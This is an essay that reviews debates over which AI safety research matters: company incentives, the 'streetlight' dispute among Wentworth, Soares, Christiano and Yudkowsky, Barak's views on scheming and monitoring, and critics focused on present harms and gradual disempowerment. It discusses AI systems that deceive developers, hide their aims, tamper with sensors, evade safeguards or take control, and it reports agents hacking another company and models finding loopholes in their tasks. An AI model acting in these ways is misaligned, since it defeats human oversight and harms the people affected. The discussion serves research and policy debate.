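*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) explains why outside safety research might displace companies' own almost one for one. Safety research protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company pays for it until another dollar would earn more spent making its models more capable. If a charity supplies some of this research, the company can buy less, and the total hardly changes.

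Others have made the same distinction between the two kinds of work. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical research would plausibly not happen otherwise and so adds to the total, while empirical research makes less difference. *Illegible and Legible problems both exist in AI safety research* says, in Dai's terms, that legible problems are more likely to get solved by default before AI becomes dangerous.

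The objection is that companies under pressure may not do the work. A company that fears losing customers to a rival can release a model with a known fault, especially if the harm would fall mostly on other people. Its research may also make a fault harder to see without removing it. The post on equilibrium accepts the second point and argues that people who care about catastrophic risk should do safety work inside companies, partly so that companies don't "just paper over problems".

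The same objection applies to Dai's argument. He thinks that work on legible problems can do harm, because solving them lets companies deploy powerful AI sooner, while the obscure problems remain. This assumes that leaders would otherwise wait. A commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. If leaders do wait, they have a strong reason to fund the solutions themselves. If they don't, outside work on legible problems speeds up deployment less, and may be work that nobody else would do.

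Companies don't take up everything that is easy to measure, either. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney and Guest also asked whether each line of research would help a company's reputation, ease its regulatory burden or make its products more useful. They found three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect these incentives to grow much.

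One was *model organisms*, the deliberately flawed models on Gao's list, which belong to current-model research. The others were systems that are safe by design, for instance because someone has proved how they will behave, and the risks from AI systems interacting with one another. These are forecasts from 2024, but they show that a funder can't assume companies will do research just because it yields quick results.

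Companies' incentives also change. The post on equilibrium says that until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to existential risk, and suggests that this changed after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. If so, the same grant for measurable work could have been a good use of money in 2023 and a poor one in 2026, even if nobody changed their mind about where the danger lies.

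RLHF shows how hard it is to say what companies would have done. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method, wrote the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and a critic argued in the comments that RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT. The critic said that before ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from the same group.

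Christiano doubted that everyone else would have ignored RLHF, and thought the team behind ChatGPT would have used it or something equally good without his work. He thought the most compelling argument against his own impact was that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so "you could have just waited until people would do it anyway".

The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. The critic thought Sydney was commercially unviable and predicted that Microsoft would have to adopt RLHF. If Sydney was indeed trained without it, the case supports both sides. A company in a race released a product without the better technique, as the objection implies, but it then had a commercial reason to fix faults that every user could see.

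Whether an outsider should choose measurable work depends on how much of their own effort companies drop when outsiders supply more, and on how soon companies would have done the work themselves. If p = 0.75, a = b and each area has 50 people in total, including company staff, one more person on measurable work would add three times as much as one more on hard-to-measure work. That advantage disappears if companies cut their own effort by two thirds of a person for every outsider who joins. If they cut less, the outsider should still choose measurable work.

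Researchers could estimate the fraction of work that companies would have done anyway by tracking company teams after an outside group in the same area receives a large grant, and again after a funder leaves. Staff counts alone would mislead, since a public accident could make everyone hire at once. Researchers could also check how often companies released models with faults that their own tests had found, and how long similar faults lasted with and without outside help. Work that companies would do only after a catastrophe should not count toward the fraction.

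Measurable work might achieve little even where companies don't cut back. According to the post on equilibrium, visible failures make companies and governments more careful, so work that prevents small failures also reduces the alarm that leads to larger safety efforts. The post makes an exception for ambitious alignment research, which has little effect on how many failures people see. The argument depends on small failures leading to useful action, and the Grok contract gives some reason to doubt that they do.

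### What the model leaves out

The use of square roots is a modeling choice. If returns diminished faster, and value grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the best ratio would be pa/((1 − p)b), without the square. With a = b, someone with p = 0.2 would then want a 20/80 split instead of 6/94, and 90/10 would be right only for someone with p = 0.9. People with different values of p would still disagree, but less sharply.

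The model also includes only two kinds of danger. Leaded petrol fits neither, because people could see the harm and act on it, but only after decades of damage. A danger that some measurable tests catch and others miss also fits neither. If the model included more kinds, two people could agree on how much risk stays hidden and still want different research because they expect different hidden failures.

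A more serious omission is spillover. The model assumes that people doing measurable work learn nothing about hidden dangers. Suppose instead that each of them contributes half as much against a hidden danger as a specialist would. For someone with p = 0.2 and a = b, the best split becomes about 22/78, and a 90/10 split yields 92 percent of the attainable value, up from 54 percent. Gao and Wentworth were in effect arguing about the size of this contribution.

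Finally, the model treats researchers as interchangeable and their skills as fixed. Wentworth thinks few of them could make progress on the hard problems. If only ten of the hundred could, 90/10 would be the best available split even at p = 0.2.

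## Pessimists and optimists on research with current AI models

Gao and Wentworth disagreed about how much experiments with today's AI systems help with much smarter ones, and many others in the field disagree about this too. Here, a *pessimist* is someone who expects the decisive alignment failures to stay hidden until nobody can fix them, and an *optimist* is someone who expects failures to show up early enough to fix. An optimist in this sense may still be very worried. Christiano, for example, is an optimist who thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity.

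### What Wentworth claims and where he sends the reader

Wentworth is a pessimist, and *The Field of AI Alignment* is the fullest statement of the streetlight accusation. He had hoped that alignment would settle on shared problems and methods, as mature sciences do, and then progress much faster. In December 2024 he wrote that this hope was basically dead, and that the field had settled to some degree, but on easy problems instead of "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He thinks the large majority of safety researchers and activists have made this mistake.

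Wentworth declines to argue the point for each line of research and instead refers readers to his series of posts, *Why Not Just…*, and to a post by Nate Soares. He apologises to the researchers he criticises and asks them to argue there.

Wentworth gives one example of a hard problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows. If an AI system can tamper with the cameras and instruments that people use to check on it, they may be unable to detect a failure, so they can't learn from it, test a remedy or use it as a training example. He thinks the core of ELK is how to manage without any trustworthy sensors, and that most people who reach this question turn back to easier ones.

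He doesn't object to experiments as such. The people he saw making progress were at ILIAD, a theory conference, but he adds that people who aren't theorists can make progress too. He had also told Gao that interpretability might be on track if it had more time.

### Two plans that Soares thinks miss the problem

Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered foundational research, goes through about a dozen research plans in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. He asks whether each one deals with what he calls the *sharp left turn*, a point at which he expects an AI system's abilities, but not its alignment, to suddenly start working in a wide range of new situations.

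One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at any chosen goal through the sharp left turn, when its abilities rapidly increase. He illustrates this with the simpler goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, yet he thinks a system that had learned to make diamond-like things in training would do something else after the sharp left turn. Soares thinks the truthfulness plan assumes a solution to an even harder problem, because truthfulness is harder to define. It depends on what the system's operators believe and on which ways of putting its thoughts into their words would mislead them.

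Another plan is a version of ELK. Developers train a second AI system alongside the main one, to read the main system's knowledge and report when it begins to consider deception. A third system uses these reports to bring out the bad behaviour during training, so that training can correct it. Soares has two main objections.

The main system's new abilities might not come from training. Most of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks, and very little from recent genetic changes. If an AI system learned in a similar way, further training might not affect the part that had gone wrong.

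The second system might also stop understanding the first. Soares imagines scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and decode the visual cortex. Their tools work well up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology. If the second system kept up with the first, it would have gone through a sharp left turn too, and people would need some way to keep the second system honest.

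Both objections depend heavily on the turn being sharp. If new abilities arrive gradually and through training, developers can retrain the second system as the first one changes. Soares says he is describing his view without fully arguing for it. He also wrote most of the exchanges with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their plans. Readers who follow Wentworth's link will therefore get a clear account of what Soares expects, but less help judging whether he is right.

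Soares wants more interpretability research and does not oppose work on current models, though he thinks interpretability researchers aim too low. He says he would start to like humanity's odds if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans that would each solve a big part of the problem if they worked. But he predicts "death by problem not assailed" because he thinks most of the hours in the field go to other work.

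### The reverse charge

A commenter on Wentworth's post held nearly the opposite view of the field's history. The commenter called foundational research "a castle in the clouds" and thought alignment research was not grounded in reality until people began to experiment on real models. They thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to start.

The commenter says the early arguments relied on loose analogies, especially with evolution, and on convenient assumptions. Theorists sometimes assumed that an AI system had infinite computing power, or that a strict boundary separated its decision-making from the outside world. But the neural networks that succeeded in the 2010s run on finite computers. Researchers can probe and alter their insides, and decision theory describes their behaviour poorly. Even a correct theorem would have been useless, because nobody knew how to apply it to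 a network.

The commenter also says people stuck with theory because speculating is fun, while experiments involve drudgery. Wentworth similarly thinks his opponents have picked the more comfortable work.

Another commenter defended the theorists, arguing that people in every technical field study what their models predict at infinity. The commenter added that foundational researchers had spent years on the lack of a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, while most machine learning researchers ignored it. The commenter also asked for "grounded" predictions about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person. One prediction offered in response was that its behaviour would be a collection of rules of thumb. The commenter was willing to bet against this, because a system that reflects on and improves itself would probably outgrow such rules. The commenter thought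 the other predictions missed what matters, such as whether the system would resist human control.

Both sides' positions looked weak after this exchange. Experiments on a chatbot are grounded in facts about that chatbot, but applying the results to a superintelligence requires an argument that it would behave similarly. The theorists are studying the right kind of system if their assumptions about superintelligence hold, but they have few ways to check those assumptions.

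A third commenter cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who pointed out in 2017 that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. This is a good argument for building things to see how they work, but the history of steam engines is less reassuring about safety. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a rough estimate, made with a chatbot's help, that making them reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. For much of that time, engines that worked well also exploded and killed people, and engineers were able to learn from the explosions because none of them killed everyone.

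The later reviewer who defended much of the alleged streetlighting as tractable also thought most of Wentworth's post reflected a difference in taste, since Wentworth likes approaches that resemble physics and the average alignment researcher doesn't. But the reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

A comment on the post adds support for tractability by pointing out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Their lists all differ, so most must be wrong, and someone who commits to one may spend years on an irrelevant problem. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who tells researchers to work on the hard part, but also for the reviewer, because it is hard to say which results reduce the risk if nobody knows which problems matter.

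### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Whether lessons carry over is a *crux* for many people here, meaning that if they changed their minds about it, they would also change their conclusion. It corresponds to spillover in the model of the field with 100 researchers. Moderate spillover made a 90/10 split look much less wasteful to someone who expected the danger to stay hidden.

Soares discusses a real case with Stuart Armstrong, whose company was working on image classifiers. In the labelled training images, each person's facial expression matched the word written on the image. The classifier was then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A well-designed classifier should detect that the labels could refer to either the expression or the word, and ask its trainers which they meant. Armstrong hoped to extend the method to language models and other agents, so that when a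 system's understanding of the world changed, its goals would change appropriately too.

Soares thought the method worth having but saw little connection between it and the problem of aiming a very capable system at anything at all. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Armstrong's team replied that it had spent years on the question and concluded that philosophy and mathematics had, perhaps temporarily, stopped producing progress. It now expected new theory to come from practical experiments, and said some already had.

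Pessimists most like to cite human evolution as evidence that alignment won't carry over. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this a weak analogy because developers can shape an AI system's training deliberately. He prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding. He thinks humans actively bred to be friendly and corrigible would quite likely stay so across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond that range.

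*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* offers a more personal example. Its author knows that hormones such as oxytocin are evolution's way of getting people to form families, yet is happily married with a child. The author concludes that a method of motivating a mind can work even if the mind fully understands it, so people may not need to outwit a superintelligence to align it. But the author also reports having seriously considered becoming a sperm donor, which would have served evolution's goal far better, and never getting around to it. Soares could use this example too, since the author understood evolution's goal and still pursued something else.

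Christiano's stronger argument is that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a system's alignment to survive a leap from low to high intelligence. Developers keep training the system as it improves, so its alignment only has to survive many small steps. Soares answers that some of the improvement may happen outside training. The small steps are also less reassuring if developers can't tell after each one whether the system is still aligned.

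Wentworth locates these disagreements differently, by finding what he calls the *delta*. He compares two people's views of the world to two copies of a computer program that differ in a single number, which could be enough to produce very different outputs. His 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* applies this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and the best-known pessimist. Wentworth's best guess is that they differ about whether AI will think in human concepts.

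Wentworth accepts a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many concepts pick out patterns so useful that almost any capable mind would find them. A strong AI would then have something close to the human concept of a tree, and people could find that concept in the AI and refer to it. Wentworth says Yudkowsky expects the AI's concepts to be alien wherever it matters. If so, people could not reliably tell the AI what they want, because the AI could not represent what they want, and interpretability would produce only rough correlations. Wentworth says a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable in that case, and he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point at 10 to 20 percent.

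According to a reply that defends the pessimistic view more carefully, an AI system might well share the human concept of an electron, but not concepts that depend on what the thinker is like. For example, "easy to understand" might mean nothing to a system that never experiences effort. Corrigibility and human values depend heavily on what humans are like, so a system could know physics as people do and still lack the concepts needed for alignment.

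Research on current models could test part of this. If interpretability researchers found that different models represent physical objects in similar ways but ethical ideas in different ways, that would be evidence for the reply. One commenter on the streetlight post cites an experiment in which networks formed similar representations even of unfamiliar data. Another commenter doubts that a much more advanced system would use the same concepts, and the experiment could not settle that question.

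### Will failures be visible before they are irreversible?

Christiano was replying to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published earlier in 2022. Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a misaligned system would be able to kill them. Christiano agrees, but thinks Yudkowsky often shifts from this to the different claim that people can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. He says researchers already have toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability that nobody can meet yet, and that working on these gives them feedback long before lives depend on the result.

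The hardest case is a system that behaves well to fool its developers, since this could hide every other problem. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, in systems too weak to do much harm. If they never solve it, deception alone kills them, and the other problems make no difference. If they solve it, they can see the other problems. He concludes that whether deception hides other problems has little effect on the overall chance of success.

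He also doubts that a dangerous system could conceal its abilities. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that hold back. So before any system can design molecular machines, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument about abilities, but it does less to rule out hidden aims, because a system could demonstrate everything it can do and still conceal its aims.

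Christiano concedes a good deal to the pessimists. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks experiments with current systems can teach people a lot, but he also says that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever research is most tractable. This amounts to a streetlight accusation. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which leans toward Yudkowsky's side, grants that Christiano's list touches on most of the key points in dispute.

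In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano disagree because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. Christiano had written that in virtually every domain, checking something is much easier than producing it. If Christiano is right, people can give alignment research to AI systems and judge the results. Experiments that make today's models more honest and useful would then be a step toward solving the hard problems, even if the experiments never addressed those problems directly.

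Wentworth looks around his house and draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if he picked an object at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have the same kind of flaw, because the people who order it don't know what to look for. He sees almost no chance that Christiano is right about checking, though he thinks people might be able to hand over most alignment work to AI.

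One commenter had the opposite experience with household goods. When they learned more about popular products, they mostly found clever features. A buyer also only needs to end up better off than without the product, even if they miss some flaws. A second commenter divided hard-to-check work into work the reviewer can't follow and work that looks fine but isn't. A reviewer can reject code they can't follow or ask for an explanation, so the real risk is the second kind. The commenter thought this was rare with a good reviewer, and not disastrous if the whole system could tolerate some errors.

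A pessimist would deny that this last condition holds for superintelligence. Household goods are an imperfect comparison for both sides, since refrigerator manufacturers rarely try to deceive customers about anything as serious as their survival. Wentworth says his view is testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research a great many products in depth. Another commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

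The optimists have more evidence about current systems than they had in 2022. In March 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. The graphs are "fake" because he drew them from intuition. He observes that as models become more capable, they become more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. He doesn't think this is enough, because models are still sometimes dishonest, find loopholes in their tasks and can be tricked, and because the stakes are rising faster than alignment improves.

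Barak thinks further progress will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. He thinks the most important good news is that models don't yet show very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use one model to monitor another, even on work that people can no longer reliably supervise. He says that if models did become schemers, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. His assessment predates the Hugging Face incident by four months.

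Several readers objected that Barak was describing only the misalignment people had detected, and that there might be more. One pointed out that companies fix the misbehaviour they can see, so a model would come to look aligned whether or not it was. Barak answered with more graphs. In one, models start to develop long-term goals of their own as they get more capable, and are smart enough to hide them. In another, they already have such goals and conceal them well. He accepted that these were the scenarios that worried his critics, but he thought that tests and monitoring, though imperfect, put some limit on how far real alignment could fall below observed alignment.

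Another reader suggested treating the frequency of scheming as a product of four things:

scheming = resistance to correction × misaligned goals × evasion of safeguards × correct reasoning about its own situation

Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of the first three factors rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over several generations of models, while the last stays at 0.001. Scheming would still occur in fewer than one case in a thousand, and a graph of its frequency would look almost flat. If the last factor then rose to 0.5, the frequency would jump to about 36 percent. Barak wasn't sure he accepted the formula, because to him scheming means covertly pursuing goals unrelated to the model's instructions. Even so, both sides could endorse research that measures the factors separately in current models instead of waiting for scheming itself to appear.

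### Will dangerous AI resemble today's language models?

Even if Barak is right about every existing model, his evidence might concern the wrong kind of AI. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes takes this position in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026). He thinks people who consider superintelligence carefully have good reason to expect it to be ruthless and deceptive unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough, but that those who focus on today's language models also have good reason to believe that existing alignment methods are adequate now and may well stay so. He reconciles these views by predicting that language models will never scale up to superintelligence.

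In Byrnes's deliberately simplified account, each main camp is sure of its own arguments and so rejects the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares have thought about superintelligence for decades, so they conclude that the reassuring evidence from language models must be wrong or irrelevant. They are less sure why. The models might change character as they become more intelligent, or they might invent a different kind of AI that is dangerous. People who study language models know them well and have tested their ideas on real data, so they conclude that the arguments about superintelligence must be armchair theorising that has gone badly wrong.

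Byrnes also criticises both camps. He says that current models are nice and obedient in some contexts but defiant or plain weird in others, which is a reason to think dangerous misalignment is possible, but not that it is inevitable. Many in the language model camp expect future models to build new knowledge on top of old without limit, as human society has done for thousands of years. Byrnes replies that this process needs some standard of success to keep it from drifting into nonsense. He expects that the more a model learns from such a standard, the more ruthlessly it will pursue that standard, and that the kindness it picked up from human writing will be diluted away.

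In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Liron Shapira (2026), who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, expects AI to mature as computers did. Engineers once needed to know how electricity behaved in a computer's parts to predict what the machine would do. As the technology matured, the quirks of the hardware stopped affecting the results, so users no longer have to think about transistors. Shapira thinks today's models have something like a personality because they are still primitive. A mature superintelligence, he argues, would simply be very good at steering the world toward an outcome, and knowing its internal details would not help anyone predict what it did. He therefore dismisses most current safety research as "psychoanalysis".

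A reader of Shapira's essay thought it relied too heavily on the analogy and suggested a more direct argument. A very capable AI would contain a general problem-solving engine that could serve any goal, so safety would depend on the engine and the goals, not the model's quirks. The analogy is also compatible with much of the research Shapira dismisses. Someone who wants to know what a modern computer will do can ignore its transistors but still has to look at its software. If an AI's goals are more like software than like transistors, learning to find and change goals in current models could remain useful.

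The optimists reply that the arrival of language models was itself evidence about what dangerous AI will be like. Christiano wrote in 2022 that five years of progress in language modelling had raised the chances that training AI to imitate human thought would remain competitive when AI transforms the world, which he put at something like 50-50. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes becoming less pessimistic over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models, and offers a guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. It considers this progress too slow and calls for the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, to buy more time.

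According to the same post, a pessimist who ranks alignment with the hardest open problems in mathematics has to believe that much current safety work will be useless for controlling superintelligence, and that success requires some abstract advance hardly anyone is working on. The author doubts both claims, since engineers usually make things safe by adding one precaution after another until the result is good enough. Aircraft became safer this way, although the author acknowledges that engineers also needed a theory of how air flows, and that alignment may need a comparable theory that nobody has yet.

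How soon superintelligence arrives also matters. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if it is five years away or less, research outside the current approach to AI has very little chance of being adopted in time, however good it is. A researcher might therefore think that dangerous AI will probably be something new and still work on language models, because research is only likely to help if dangerous AI turns out to be based on them after all.

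Byrnes draws the other conclusion from his view and works on the superintelligence he expects. He says he doesn't really care what language model researchers say, then admits he is exaggerating a little. He is generally glad when people make the world of language models wiser and better, because someone will eventually invent superintelligence in that world.

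## The same charge between other views of AI risk

Byrnes and the language model researchers he ignores both fear an AI system that people can no longer control. Critics who fear other things think both are looking for risk in the wrong place. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, a participant from the arts and humanities mentions the wonderful stories in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. These stories make AGI easy to talk about, but that "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies". In this version of the accusation, vivid thought experiments draw people's attention to AGI, whereas Wentworth blamed quick results.

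### Present harms first

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the priorities of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people. They worry about unaccountable companies and governments that use AI to discriminate or mislead voters, exploit the workers who train it, or put data centres where people are short of water. They also take long-term risks seriously. They expect human rights violations to weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so can't deal with threats to human survival. They think this is about as plausible a way for civilisation to end as misaligned AI.

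Investigation and legal accountability are central to this view. AlgorithmWatch builds tools for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and its reporters investigate data centres and working conditions. It examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards often did not recognise regional candidates and so did not protect them.

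To Loi and colleagues, research on aligning superhuman AI looks misdirected. As evidence of the funding it receives, they cite OpenAI's grants, the British government's Alignment Project, and $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. They blame a calculation often made by followers of *longtermism*, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. The calculation multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of lives that extinction would prevent. To use invented numbers, if the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would count for as much as saving ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. No election safeguard could count for as much under this calculation. Loi and colleagues object that the probability is only somebody's opinion, and that a large enough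 number cannot simply outweigh a person's rights.

They then argue, in something close to a streetlight accusation, that risks with "shorter, more model-able pathways" get priority because a long causal chain, like the one from rights violations to a failure of cooperation, is hard to model. They say it would take empirical research to find out how common this bias is, so their explanation for alignment's funding remains a hypothesis. The $336 million figure also doesn't show that alignment gets too much money, because they give no comparable figure for present harms. The count of 2,182 safety papers, about 1 percent of which studied people, supports their complaint better, although researchers who study discrimination may not label their papers as safety research.

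The attack on longtermism also does not apply to many of the people it targets. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within twenty years can make this a priority without counting future generations. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. To answer this person, Loi and colleagues must rely on their other argument, that nobody has good grounds for the 1 percent.

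A pessimist could also make the accusation in return, because discrimination and polluted rivers leave records that journalists can find and courts can examine, while an AI system's hidden aims leave none. Loi and colleagues say that talk of extinction draws attention away from impacts that are harder to quantify. Each side can therefore describe its own subject as the one outside the streetlight, because documents about discrimination and pollution are easy to find and equations about extinction are easy to write.

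### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Such critics often assume that attention to extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

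They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated statements about what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third, they rated statements about how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

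As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms should have fallen. Instead, they rose on the same scale by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after adjustment for the large number of tests.

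The strongest evidence for the critics came from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which chance could easily explain. Participants in the third experiment also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

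Five headlines in one sitting are much less exposure than years of news coverage, and a lack of consistent evidence for distraction does not prove that it never happens. More importantly, the experiments measured public concern, not research effort. A participant can rate both kinds of harm ten out of ten, but money or time spent looking for hidden aims can't also be spent on discrimination. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public forgets about bias when it hears about extinction, but they have little bearing on AlgorithmWatch's complaint about money.

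### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want more work on how people and institutions use AI, but they start from a forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects to take decades, with people in control throughout. They compare AI with electricity, which barely raised productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

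Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most important dangers come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. The results could include mass surveillance, lost jobs, a weaker press and more power in fewer hands. They consider these dangers extremely serious but unlikely to end humanity, and they doubt that a misaligned AI will do so either. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, they say, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They treat deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

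On this view, the most important safety work happens outside the model. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The chatbot can't distinguish this email from ordinary marketing, because the request doesn't mention the criminal's plan. Training chatbots to refuse harmful requests does little to stop such attacks, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They don't oppose refusal training, which they think deters casual offenders. But they say safety research concentrates on what models could do and has neglected what criminals actually do with them. Even the AI Incident Database, which records harm from AI, relies on what the news happens to report.

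Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to a streetlight accusation when they discuss benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at. Preparing a legal filing requires judgement and has no answer key. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work. A good score can also be badly misleading. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

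Their case for giving catastrophic misalignment low priority depends on classing it as a *speculative* risk, one that may turn out to be zero when people learn more. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can foresee, so more observation will not eliminate it.

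*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects setting such risks apart and then giving them less attention. The asteroid example supports this position. Astronomers responded to the 2 percent risk by taking more measurements, and if those had not settled the matter, the risk would have justified as much preparation as any other 2 percent risk. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they say research could show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story hold for real systems. On their own view, then, some alignment research is worth doing.

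Their objection is much stronger against policies that assume one view of AI is correct. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the restriction concentrates power, which is one of the dangers they fear most. Making powerful models freely available avoids that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. So each camp can accuse the other of doing harm, which is a more serious charge than looking in the wrong place.

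Like Loi and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody can do either for AI. They would presumably refuse to supply a value for p in the model of a field with 100 researchers. But a funder still has to divide the budget, and in that model the best division depends on p and the two tractabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest more money for research that matters if AI is a normal technology, and they call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy".

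Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, don't expect experts to reach a consensus. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that people can hold contradictory worldviews, each of which seems tautological to those who hold it. This may be why people who make streetlight accusations so often don't argue for their view of where the danger lies.

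### Gradual loss of human influence

Narayanan and Kapoor think erosion of trust and democracy is serious but survivable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that similar trends could end in human extinction. In their account, this could happen even if every system did what its owner asked, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to seize power.

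Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers earn about 60 percent of America's national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of its spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police willing to follow orders. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies and states that insist on using people will lose to those that don't. A state that lives off taxes on AI companies will then have less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live off oil, where governments depend less on their citizens and citizens take less part in politics.

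People also can't count on one institution to correct another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. This would ease the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living and the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

The oil states are suggestive, but they still need people to run their offices and armies, and nobody has seen a state that doesn't. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts an additional 50 percent chance on humanity gradually handing over control in a way that leads to its extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers and armies still needed people,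 the handover of control would stall too.

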